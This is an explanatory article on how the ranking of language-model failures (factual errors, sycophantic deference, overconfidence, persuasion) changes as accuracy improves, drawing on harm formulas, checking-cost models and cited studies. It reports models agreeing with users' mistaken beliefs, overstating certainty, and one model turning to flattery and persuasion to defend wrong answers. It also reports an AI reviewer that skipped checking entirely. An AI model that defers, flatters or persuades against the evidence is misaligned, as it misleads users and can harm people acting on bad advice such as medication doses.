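# How the ranking of AI model failures changes as factual accuracy improves

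## What counts as a failure and how harms are compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce answers that mislead readers. The most familiar failure is the false statement. Newer models make fewer false statements, and more people act on what the models produce. Some researchers and journalists therefore suspect that a growing share of the harm comes from answers that agree with a mistaken user, sound more certain than they should, or persuade people to believe or do things. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a failure and how the harms from different kinds of failure are compared.

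### One question, four failures

A *factual error* is a false statement about the world that a model makes without pressure from the user. For example, someone asks a chatbot how many painkiller tablets they may take in a day, and it answers six when the leaflet sets the limit at four. When the model invents the content, such as a dosing guideline that does not exist, the error is usually called a "hallucination".

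If the chatbot says that six is definitely the limit, although it gets only seven in ten such questions right, it also shows *overconfidence*, which means expressing more certainty than its rate of being right warrants. Or the user might write that they are fairly sure the limit is six, and the chatbot agrees, although it would have answered four to a neutral question. This is *deference*, which most researchers call sycophancy. It means agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user against the evidence or against the model's own better answer. The chatbot might also argue for six by citing patients who tolerated it and leaving out the ones it harmed. This is a *persuasion failure*, which means moving a user's belief further than the evidence supports, or moving it through false or misleading claims. All four are *failure modes*, recurring ways in which a model's output goes wrong.

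Different kinds of failure can produce the same wrong answer, which makes them hard to classify. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists two kinds of sycophancy about facts. A model can accept a user's false claim, or it can overlook a false assumption in a question, such as by giving a timetable to a user who asks how to space out their six tablets when six is the wrong dose. A fact-checker would log both as factual errors. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) merges a different pair of failures by defining hallucination as the high-confidence assertion of falsehoods. It also derives hallucination and sycophancy from the same mathematics. In both, the model optimizes for something easy to observe, such as fluency or the user's agreement, because it cannot distinguish that from accuracy or honesty.

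Some failures contain no false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as affirming the user in a way that displaces independent judgement, which can include calling a user's plan to stop taking their tablets "a brave decision". A model that changes its answer when the user objects is not always being sycophantic, however. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats conformity as a function of the model's own uncertainty, and a model that was uncertain whether the answer was four or six has some reason to change it.

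These choices change the numbers a great deal. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but a switch from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The simplest way to separate deference from factual error is by cause. A false figure counts as deference if the model would have given the right one in response to a neutral question, and as a factual error if it gives everyone the same false figure. This rule doesn't cover overconfidence, which concerns how the model states an answer, whatever that answer is. Flattery can also accompany any answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose a model's mistakes. The harder they pushed, the more the model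 tried persuasion techniques, including flattery, to defend its position.

### Why a count of errors does not rank harms

An ordinary benchmark counts a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling as one error each. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and scored every answer for severity, from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. To compare the severe end of the scale, Wang borrowed a formula from seismology:

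$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here $N$ is the number of errors at least as severe as $m$, and a small $b$ means severe errors are not much rarer than mild ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but $b$ was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. On the fitted curve, each extra point of severity reduces $N$ about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek and 13-fold for Ministral.

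Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. This count uses human ratings; with AI judges alone, it was 31. The slope was barely related to a simpler measure, the share of errors that were severe, so the exact sizes should be read with caution. Wang also found that larger models made fewer small errors, but that a relatively higher fraction of their errors were catastrophic fabrications. If that held generally, a falling error rate would not reliably indicate falling harm. But the correlation reverses when one fits the curve from a lower severity cutoff, and the tests did not include the proprietary frontier models that most people use.

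Medical notes show the same problem. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 AI-written consultation notes sentence by sentence. They found 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omissions, so omissions were about nine times as common. But 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, so major omissions were only about three times as common as major hallucinations. Major errors were those that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. An error could therefore be rated major even if a doctor would always catch it and lose only a minute correcting it.

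Omissions are also hard to place in the four-way list of false statements, deference, overconfidence and persuasion. A chatbot that gives the right maximum number of tablets but doesn't mention that the user's cold remedy contains the same drug has said nothing false and deferred to nobody. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Following the advice directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A ranking of the four listed failures may therefore leave out the largest source of severe harm in medicine. How bad these rates look also depends on what they are compared with, since doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the same cases, more than following any model's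 advice.

### A ranking method from engineering

Engineers have long had to rank failures that have little in common. Their standard tool is *failure mode and effects analysis*, which the US military developed in the 1940s, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Analysts list every way a system can fail and rate each one by how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does damage.

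Hospitals use a version of this method. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2017), a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, detection and severity, where a 10 for detection means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. In the worked example, on dispensing medicines, nurses bypassing the procedure for taking drugs from storage scores 7 for occurrence, 5 for detection and 8 for severity, which gives 280. A first dose given before a pharmacist has reviewed the order is nearly as common, at 6, and has the same detection score, but it scores only 1 for severity, which gives 30. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted a closely related method to clinical text written by language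 models.

Applied to the painkiller, the method separates answers that a fact-checker would treat alike. The leaflet exposes a bare "six" to anyone who looks. A tone of certainty makes looking seem unnecessary, and a user who already believed in six has even less reason to open the box. If so, the same false figure deserves a different detection score depending on how it arrived. (In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's example all eight failures get a 5 for detection, so that column has no effect on their order. For language models it is the column in dispute.)

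The scores themselves are weak. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although staff reported these failures most often, in seven of the 22 relevant incidents. Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores, because the scores are ranks and an 8 for severity is not twice as bad as a 4. A severity of 3 and two other scores of 8 give 192, as do a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second. Different teams analysing the same process may also assign different risks and so choose different priorities, according to *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, an entry in the glossary of AHRQ PSNet, a US government site.

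It is still useful to ask how often a failure occurs, how bad it is, and how likely it is to go unnoticed. Measured quantities can replace the scores, and a harm formula can then validly multiply the failure rate, the probability that the failure is accepted, and the severity of its consequences.

### Trust, reliance and checking

With a chatbot, it is usually the user who has to detect the fault. The detection score therefore depends on what users believe and do, which researchers describe with several easily confused terms.

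| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user's attitude: how far they believe the model will be right | A user thinks the chatbot is nearly always right about doses |
| Reliance | The user's behaviour: whether they act on the output | The user takes the number of tablets the chatbot gave |
| Acceptance rate | The share of a model's faulty outputs that users act on without catching the fault | Of 100 users who get a wrong limit, 40 follow it: 40% |
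| Overreliance | Accepting wrong advice | The chatbot answers six and the user takes six |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | The chatbot answers four and the user takes six anyway |
| Automation bias | Favouring a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement | The user reads "four" on the leaflet and still follows the chatbot's six |
| Complacency | Monitoring a machine less because one expects it to work | After a month of right answers, the user stops opening the leaflet |
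| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right, in a model or in a user's trust | Answers that a model gives as "90% sure" turn out right nine times in ten |

Many of the failures above can be described as bad calibration, but what follows depends more on the distinction between trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. People may have to rely on a system they distrust. Trust and reliance can even move in opposite directions. If a clinic loses half its staff, the remaining nurses may think less of the chatbot than before but consult it more, because there is nobody else to ask. A patient may like the chatbot more every month but still use the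 leaflet instead.

Access to a strong model also does not guarantee that people will rely on it. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than without it, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

Trust is hard to measure by asking people about it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. They struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, and their judgements did not become better calibrated as they saw more cases. Fifteen cases is a small number, but many surveys of trust ask people about a chatbot in general without showing them any cases.

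Measures of behaviour also miss deference, where a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score only the cases in which the person and the machine start out disagreeing. They would leave out a user who wrongly thinks the answer is six tablets and hears "six" from the chatbot. An older scoring scheme does count that user as over-relying, but it cannot show whether the chatbot made any difference. Neither scheme captures the harm, which is that the user might have checked if the chatbot hadn't agreed.

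### Three claims in one worry

Axios described a popular worry that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch its serious mistakes, and that they might stop checking altogether if it is accurate often enough. Wu and colleagues assume something similar about doctors, based on earlier work on automation bias. Their own trial tested a different question, whether AI help improves treatment plans.

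The Axios article contains no measurement of how checking has changed as models improved, and it treats two mechanisms as one. First, obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, so the errors that get through are the plausible ones. This would happen even if users stayed equally vigilant. Second, people check less. Only this second mechanism could involve growing trust, and it may not involve trust at all, since the article also mentions a study of service workers in which the main reason AI output went unchecked was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

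The idea that deference, overconfidence and persuasion now matter more could mean that they cause a larger share of all the harm. Their share can grow through a *composition effect*, in which factual errors become rarer and nothing else changes, including how users behave. Showing that the share has grown would require measuring the harm from every failure mode at two dates, with the same rule at both for counting harm that involves more than one failure mode.

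It could also mean that each instance does more harm than it used to. If this happens because users check less and accept more, it is a *trust effect*. The best evidence would come from experiments that give people the same faulty answer after different experiences with a model and compare how often they accept it. To attribute a difference to trust, the experimenters would also have to measure trust and checking, since hurry or a lack of alternatives can raise acceptance too. Someone who no longer opens the leaflet will miss a plain false figure as readily as a flattering one, so a trust effect changes the ranking only if it is stronger for some failures than for others.

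Or it could mean that the total harm from these failures is growing. That total depends on how many people use the models, what they ask and what they then do, so benchmarks and laboratory experiments can't measure it. Measuring it requires usage records and some count of the resulting injuries, bad decisions or false beliefs. The total can fall while the share rises, if all kinds of failure are becoming rarer but factual errors are declining fastest. The total can also rise while each failure does less harm, because many more people are asking chatbots about their medication.

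## Why the ranking can change when accuracy rises

A faulty answer does no harm until someone acts on it. The harm that a failure mode does per answer is therefore the product of three quantities:

$$H = f \times a \times L$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that contain the failure, $a$ is its acceptance rate, and $L$ is the average loss when a user acts on it. Multiplying $H$ by the number of answers gives the total harm. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the first two terms in a model of workers paid to check AI output. In that model, the chance of a wrong final result is the AI's error rate times the chance that the worker misses the error.

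### A reversal with and without trust

Suppose that every faulty answer does one unit of harm if the user acts on it. A model makes factual errors in 10% of its answers, and users act on half of them. It defers to a mistaken user in 5% of its answers, and users act on 60% of those. Its successor makes factual errors in 2% of its answers but defers just as often. Users trust the successor more, so they act on 80% of its factual errors and 90% of its deferential answers. Harm from factual errors falls from 0.050 to 0.016 units per answer, while harm from deference rises from 0.030 to 0.045. Deference now causes more harm than factual errors, although total harm has fallen from 0.080 to 0.061.

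It is tempting to blame the growing trust for this. Changing one thing at a time gives a different answer:

| | Factual errors | Deference | Total | Deference's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old acceptance | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 37.5% |
| New model, old acceptance | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 75% |
| Old model, higher acceptance | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 36% |
| New model, higher acceptance | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 74% |

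The drop in factual errors reverses the order on its own. Higher acceptance makes the new model's total harm about half as large again as it would have been, but it slightly reduces deference's share, because acceptance grew 1.6-fold for factual errors and only 1.5-fold for deference. The ratio of the two harms makes the reason plain:

$$\frac{H_d}{H_f} = \frac{f_d}{f_f} \times \frac{a_d}{a_f} \times \frac{L_d}{L_f}$$

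with $d$ for deference and $f$ in the subscript for factual errors. If trust multiplies both acceptance rates by the same number, that number cancels. Trust raises the level of harm, but it changes the ranking only if it raises acceptance by a larger factor for one failure than for another.

The acceptance rate for faulty answers also cannot exceed 100%. It can double for a failure that half of users catch, but it can rise by only a ninth for one that a tenth of users catch. If users accepted everything, the ranking would depend only on frequency and loss. Growing trust therefore has the most room to increase harm from failures that users used to catch, which probably don't include answers that agree with the user.

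The table uses equal losses only for simplicity. In its last row, factual errors would rank first again if the loss from each were more than 2.8 times the loss from a deferential error. That could happen if the errors that remain in better models are the worst ones, as Wang's results on fabrications suggest they might be.

The harms above are measured per answer, so total harm also depends on how many questions people ask. In the example, total harm returns to its old level once people ask 31% more questions, and the total from deference is above its old level even if they ask no more than before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a review agency halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

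### When checking stops paying

The table takes acceptance rates as given. In practice they depend on whether users check, and checking takes time. A user who wants to keep their own costs down should check only if

$$\text{error rate} \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of checking}$$

In a simple example, a wrong answer costs the user $100, and checking an answer costs $5 and catches every error. Checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of answers are wrong. The old model is wrong 8% of the time, with 6% of answers wrong because of factual errors and 2% because the model defers to the user. Unchecked answers would cost the user an average of $8 each, so the user checks them and neither kind of error does any harm. The new model is wrong 4% of the time, 2% for each kind. Checking would now save an average of only $4 per answer, less than the $5 it costs, so the user stops. The average loss from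 each kind of error then rises from $0 to $2 per answer, even though the model defers exactly as often as before and makes far fewer factual errors.

The user's total cost has fallen from 5 to 4, and their greater trust in the AI is justified. But if each uncaught error also causes a loss of 100 to a patient or an employer, the combined cost rises from 5 to 8. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap between a worker's interests and an institution's. In the paper's model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, and a small change in ability can make a worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another, for example from doing the task by hand to handing it over unchecked. A more capable AI worsens the output of a wider range of workers who are bad at spotting errors, even though every worker in the model is rational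 and knows how good the AI is.

Checking doesn't catch every error. Huang and colleagues illustrated their model with data on clinicians reading chest X-rays, and calculated that one clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors while spending 107 seconds per case on checking. The 9% figure is weak evidence because it rests on a difference of one case. Of 38 cases, the AI alone got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI got 15.

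Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the checker decide how long to look. If an error is there, the chance of still not having found it after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. A caught error costs $R$ minutes to repair, and an uncaught one costs $L$. The checker should go on until another minute of looking saves less than a minute of expected loss. For an error rate $f$ this gives

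$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{f}{f^\dagger}, \qquad f^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}$$

and no checking at all if $f$ is below $f^\dagger$. With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $L = 600$, the threshold is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten contains an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each. If it is one in fifty, about 4 minutes will do. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in them. The better model saves time, and the finished work gets no cleaner until errors are so rare that checking stops altogether.

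This makes a drop in checking hard to interpret. People who check less may be responding correctly to a better model, in which case the harm per answer doesn't change. Lijo's formulas also give the time lost when a checker misjudges the model's reliability. A checker who thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is, but still checks a little, lets through ten times as many errors. They save about 12 minutes a draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall when the consequences of those errors are included.

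Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in financial briefs against company filings. When the reviewer knew that 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The formula recommends partial checking, but almost every review covered either every line or none, much as in the simple threshold example. The prompt stated the cost of checking and of an error, so the result is weak evidence about people, who seldom have either number.

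The reviewer also caught some kinds of error more easily than others. When its number of lookups was limited, it found 89% of the figures that came from the wrong company but only 44–67% of the other kinds. Unequal detection matters a great deal for the ranking. Go back to the user with a loss of 100 and a checking cost of 5, and suppose that checking catches 90% of factual errors but only 30% of deferential ones, perhaps because the user brings the same mistaken assumption to the check:

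| | Loss from factual errors | Loss from deference | Deference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, user checks | 0.6 | 1.4 | 70% |
| New model, user still checks | 0.2 | 1.4 | 87.5% |
| New model, user stops checking | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Checking the old model's answers reduces the loss by 6, which justifies the effort, but checking the new model's would reduce it by only 2.4, which doesn't. When the user stops checking, the loss from factual errors rises tenfold and the loss from deference rises less, so deference's share falls from 87.5% to 50%. If deference is hard to catch, its share of the remaining harm should therefore be highest among people who still check. As users come to trust the model more, each failure would do more harm and the ranking would shift back towards factual errors.

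Employers can pay people to keep checking an AI's work, but this costs more as the AI improves. If a worker earns a bonus for each error they catch, halving the number of errors halves the expected reward for the same effort, so the bonus has to double. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as errors become rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had found a version of this earlier. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they concluded that a firm might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers to find them, so that the reward for vigilance no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

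### How a better machine can lower combined accuracy

In the threshold example, a better model leads to more uncaught errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua shows that the same thing can happen when people decide case by case whether to make an effort, then tests this prediction on professional recruiters.

In his model, a recruiter must accept or reject a candidate, who is good with probability $p$. A machine gives the candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Scores have density $k s^{k-1}$ for good candidates and $k(1-s)^{k-1}$ for bad ones, so $k$ measures the machine's precision. At $k = 1$ the score is pure noise. As $k$ grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0. The recruiter sees the score and works out the posterior, the updated probability that the candidate is good:

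$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{p\,s^{k-1}}{p\,s^{k-1} + (1-p)(1-s)^{k-1}}$$

A right decision is worth 1. Studying the application always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by $C$, which is less than a half, so it guarantees a payoff of $1-C$. Relying on the score alone gives an expected payoff of $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger, where $P$ is the posterior. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise machine pushes $P$ towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter studies fewer applications.

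The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they study every application, or with a perfect one, because they can rely on its scores without studying any. With a machine in between, the recruiter sometimes relies on a confident score that is wrong, so combined accuracy falls and then rises as the machine becomes more precise. The figures below come from the formulas, with half of the candidates good and $C$ equal to 0.1. In the last column, studying an application gives the right answer only 90% of the time, rather than always, and a recruiter who studies it ignores the score.

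| Accuracy of the machine alone | Applications decided without study, if study is always right | Combined accuracy, if study is always right | Combined accuracy, if study is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 75% | 20% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 99.3% | 98.2% |

The dip in combined accuracy is shallow, never going below about 98.4%, because the recruiter skips the study only when the chance of a mistake is under 10%. The dip can be deep only if checking is very burdensome or people misjudge the machine.

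The dip also depends on the assumption that effort always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and says the curve would be J-shaped if effort sometimes gave the wrong answer. In the last column, the curve barely dips, reaching a low of 89.5% between the first two rows before it climbs. So when the person working with it is fallible, a better machine mostly helps.

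People can be very fallible. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. In the group whose use of AI was private, workers got 55% right on their own and 79% after seeing the AI's recommendations. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, as Almog had told them, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

In Almog's model, a worker has confidence $p$ in their own answer, and the AI is right with probability $\kappa$ (a different quantity from Lijo's $\kappa$). Following the AI changes expected accuracy by $\kappa - p$. If workers give up their least certain answers first, each switch tends to gain less than the one before, and once $p$ exceeds $\kappa$, further switches lower expected accuracy. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as reliance increases, with its peak where $p = \kappa$. When the AI improves,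 the peak moves towards more reliance.

The freelancers were on the rising side of that curve. When an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26% of cases instead of 31%, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. This also undercuts a second result of Dell'Acqua's, that underestimating the machine improves combined decisions, which holds in his model because extra effort there can never make anyone's answer worse. A chatbot that invites blind acceptance is a hazard for a nurse who knows the right dose, but a user who would otherwise guess would probably do better by accepting more of its answers, even if some of them are wrong.

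Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier found a similar tension in a model of an employee and an AI who both look for a good project. The AI finds one with probability $E$. If the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only when the AI fails, so effort falls as $E$ rises. It falls too, though less, if the employee has the final say but can use the AI as a backstop. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, and an employee who wants the same project as the employer, the employer's payoff is proportional to

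$$E + (1-E)^2$$

This equals 1 with no AI, drops to 0.75 when the AI succeeds half the time, and returns to 1 only when the AI is perfect. Here too, the employee would always succeed without the AI. A better AI always benefits the employer if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality or, in the quadratic case, if the employee's favourite project is worth at most half as much to the employer as the best one.

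In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), better AI never reduces the number of successful projects as long as the worker judges the AI accurately. Output can fall only if the worker overestimates the AI by a large enough factor, and it can then fall below what the worker would achieve without AI. This result and the U-shaped curve can both be right, because Qi and Wang count successes over a fixed number of working hours, whereas Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per decision.

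As an example of Qi and Wang's equations, suppose that setting up a project takes one unit of time and that one unit of review catches 63% of errors. With a useless AI, the best plan leaves 32% of projects unsuccessful. Once the AI is right half the time, the best plan is to stop reviewing, and 50% of projects fail. But the worker gets through more than twice as many projects, so successes rise by 57% and failures more than triple. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears it.

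### Why acceptance may rise unevenly

Most of these models have only one kind of error, so they describe the level of harm but not the ranking. Trust may raise acceptance of deferential errors in particular, most obviously because these errors match what the user already believes, like the chatbot's "six" for the user who was already fairly sure of six tablets. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. A scripted AI voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation. They also decided faster after a confirmation, which suggests that they gave it less thought.

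The gap between those percentages is easy to overinterpret, because people have no reason to change an answer that the AI has just endorsed, and someone who was already wrong might have stayed wrong anyway. The harm of agreeing with a wrong answer depends on how often a correction would have changed the person's mind. If every revision is a switch to the AI's choice, a person who starts out wrong stays wrong 98.8% of the time when the AI agrees and 54.3% of the time when it corrects them, so agreement adds 44.5 percentage points to the chance of staying wrong. A person who starts out right gives up the right answer 45.7% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicts them and 1.2% of the time when it agrees, also a difference of 44.5 points.

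So users accept wrong agreement far more often than wrong contradiction, but on these figures wrong agreement does no more damage per failure. If greater trust raised the 45.7% to 80%, both differences would grow to about 79 points. The differences match exactly because no diagnosis counted as correct in this design, but real users may find a correct argument more persuasive than a wrong one. Users who ask a question with no answer in mind have no belief for a factual error to contradict, and may accept the error very readily.

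*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered questions with AI help, provides stronger evidence that agreement itself influences people. Teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. When one AI had confirmed the team's wrong answer, that rose to 64.5%. Questions on which a team and an AI make the same mistake are probably harder than average, which might explain part of the increase, but the increase is very large. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people could see whether different parts of an AI system agreed with each other. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed, but people followed its advice more and caught fewer of its errors when they saw agreement.

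Agreement could harm even a perfectly rational user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* argues that when the AI selects evidence to fit such a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) considers the worry that sycophantic AI will exploit people's taste for confirmation, and says its evidence "should assuage such worries".

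The case for an uneven effect is more straightforward for overconfidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems: they overlook cues that signal an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A hedge is one such cue, and an overconfident model leaves it out. In the threshold example, with a loss of 100 and a checking cost of 5, a user who believes the model's stated confidence will check any answer given with less than 95% confidence. Suppose a group of answers is right 80% of the time. If the model says "80% sure", the user checks each answer, at a cost of 5. If it says "97% sure", the user doesn't check and expects to lose 3 per answer on average, but actually loses 20.

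For a user who ignores stated confidence and checks everything, the total is 5 in both cases. The extra harm therefore affects only users who trust the model's stated confidence, and it grows as more users do. Factual errors that the model hedges honestly don't become more dangerous as trust grows, because users who trust the hedge check the answer. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, accordingly recommends asking vendors whether a system flags its own errors before asking how accurate it is.

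As factual errors become rarer, users may get worse at noticing them, so the ranking may change less than expected from the error rates alone. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare targets. If this applies to each kind of error separately, users' acceptance of factual errors would rise faster than their acceptance of deference.

Users can also misjudge how much checking a model needs when published error rates leave out some kinds of error. Qi and Wang suggest that strong benchmark results lead people to expect the same performance on untested tasks. Suppose a user relies on published rates that cover only factual errors, and both models also make deferential errors in 2% of answers. Checking an answer means a loss of 3 and catches every error, while an uncaught error means a loss of 100, so checking is worthwhile when the error rate is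 above 3%. The old model has a published rate of 6%, so the user checks its answers and catches the deferential errors too. The new model has a published rate of 2%, so the user stops checking, even though its true error rate is 4%. The user is therefore worse off with the more accurate model, losing an average of 4 per answer instead of 3.

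## Factual errors in successive model versions

The composition effect and the drop in checking both depend on factual errors becoming rarer. The obvious way to test whether they are is to give an old model and a new one the same questions and count the mistakes. The comparison is fair only if the questions, prompts, scoring and access to web search stay the same. New questions may be harder than the old ones, while old questions may have leaked into the newer model's training data, so even the same list may not test both models equally. A longer prompt can raise a score by itself, and a strict grader finds more errors than a lenient one. A model with web search can look up the limit in the painkiller leaflet, which a predecessor without web search had to remember.

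### How far errors have fallen

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, deliberately gave up on fixed questions. Their tool, ProbeLLM, starts from questions in established benchmarks, and a language model then writes new ones, using web search and a Python interpreter to work out the right answers. Some of the new questions move to topics that the tool has not tried yet. Others vary an earlier question slightly, for instance by swapping one name for another. To decide which earlier question to build on, the tool computes a score for each:

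$$\frac{E}{N} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of follow-up questions tried along that branch, $E$ is the number the target model got wrong, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the count for the question one step back. The first term favours branches where the model keeps failing, and the second favours branches the tool has hardly explored. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

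The table gives the percentage of questions that four OpenAI models got wrong, by the benchmark that supplied the starting questions.

| Starting questions | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 76 | 71 | 31 | 27 |
| SuperGLUE (understanding language) | 78 | 57 | 42 | 21 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 80 | 65 | 22 | 25 |
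| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67 | 57 | 47 | 41 |
| Average | 75 | 63 | 36 | 29 |
| Clusters of similar failures | 16 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

ProbeLLM looks for questions that a model gets wrong, so GPT-5.2's 29% error rate is not an estimate of how often it is wrong in ordinary use. ProbeLLM also targets each model's own weak spots, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 faced different questions. Even so, the error rate fell by more than half between the two, which is good evidence that the models improved, though not of how much everyday errors fell.

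Some errors declined much more than others. Of the four question sets, the one derived from TruthfulQA had the lowest error rate for GPT-3.5 and the highest for GPT-5.2. With equal numbers of questions from each benchmark, it accounts for 22% of GPT-3.5's errors and 36% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 got fewer of these questions wrong than GPT-3.5 did, but their share of errors rose because errors on the other sets fell faster overall. The questions relate to things that people often get wrong too.

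Flaws in the test also matter more as models improve. Human reviewers judged that about 6% of ProbeLLM's questions had a wrong reference answer, and a model that answers such a question correctly loses the point. These wrong reference answers hardly affect a score of 75%, but if the same proportion applies to GPT-5.2's questions, they could explain about a fifth of its apparent errors.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop from 16 clusters to 5 as a sign that newer models are eliminating whole categories of failure. Other results give this interpretation less support. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2's failures formed ten clusters, and its average error rate was 32% or 46%, depending on the writer. For small models from the French company Mistral, the error rate fell from 81% in September 2023 to 57% in December 2025, but the failures formed 16 clusters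 at both dates.

### Which errors remain

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, came much closer to a fixed test. They gave 13 models the same questions about three Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. The models had no web search or other tools, and no time for extended reasoning. In one task, a model read a description of a function and had to name it. Cipollone and colleagues had catalogued the public functions in each version of the libraries, so they could mechanically sort wrong answers into real functions that do something else, functions from another version of the library, and names that match no function.

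These are the results, in percent, for the OpenAI models on functions in the PyTorch library that had changed between versions:

| Model | Correct | Real but wrong function | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.7 | 8.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.8 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Progress was uneven, as GPT-5 invented more names than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 invented slightly more than GPT-5.4. But from the first model to the last, invented names fell by 77%, while real but wrong names fell by only 21%. Invented names were nearly three times as common as real but wrong ones in the first model, and less common in the last.

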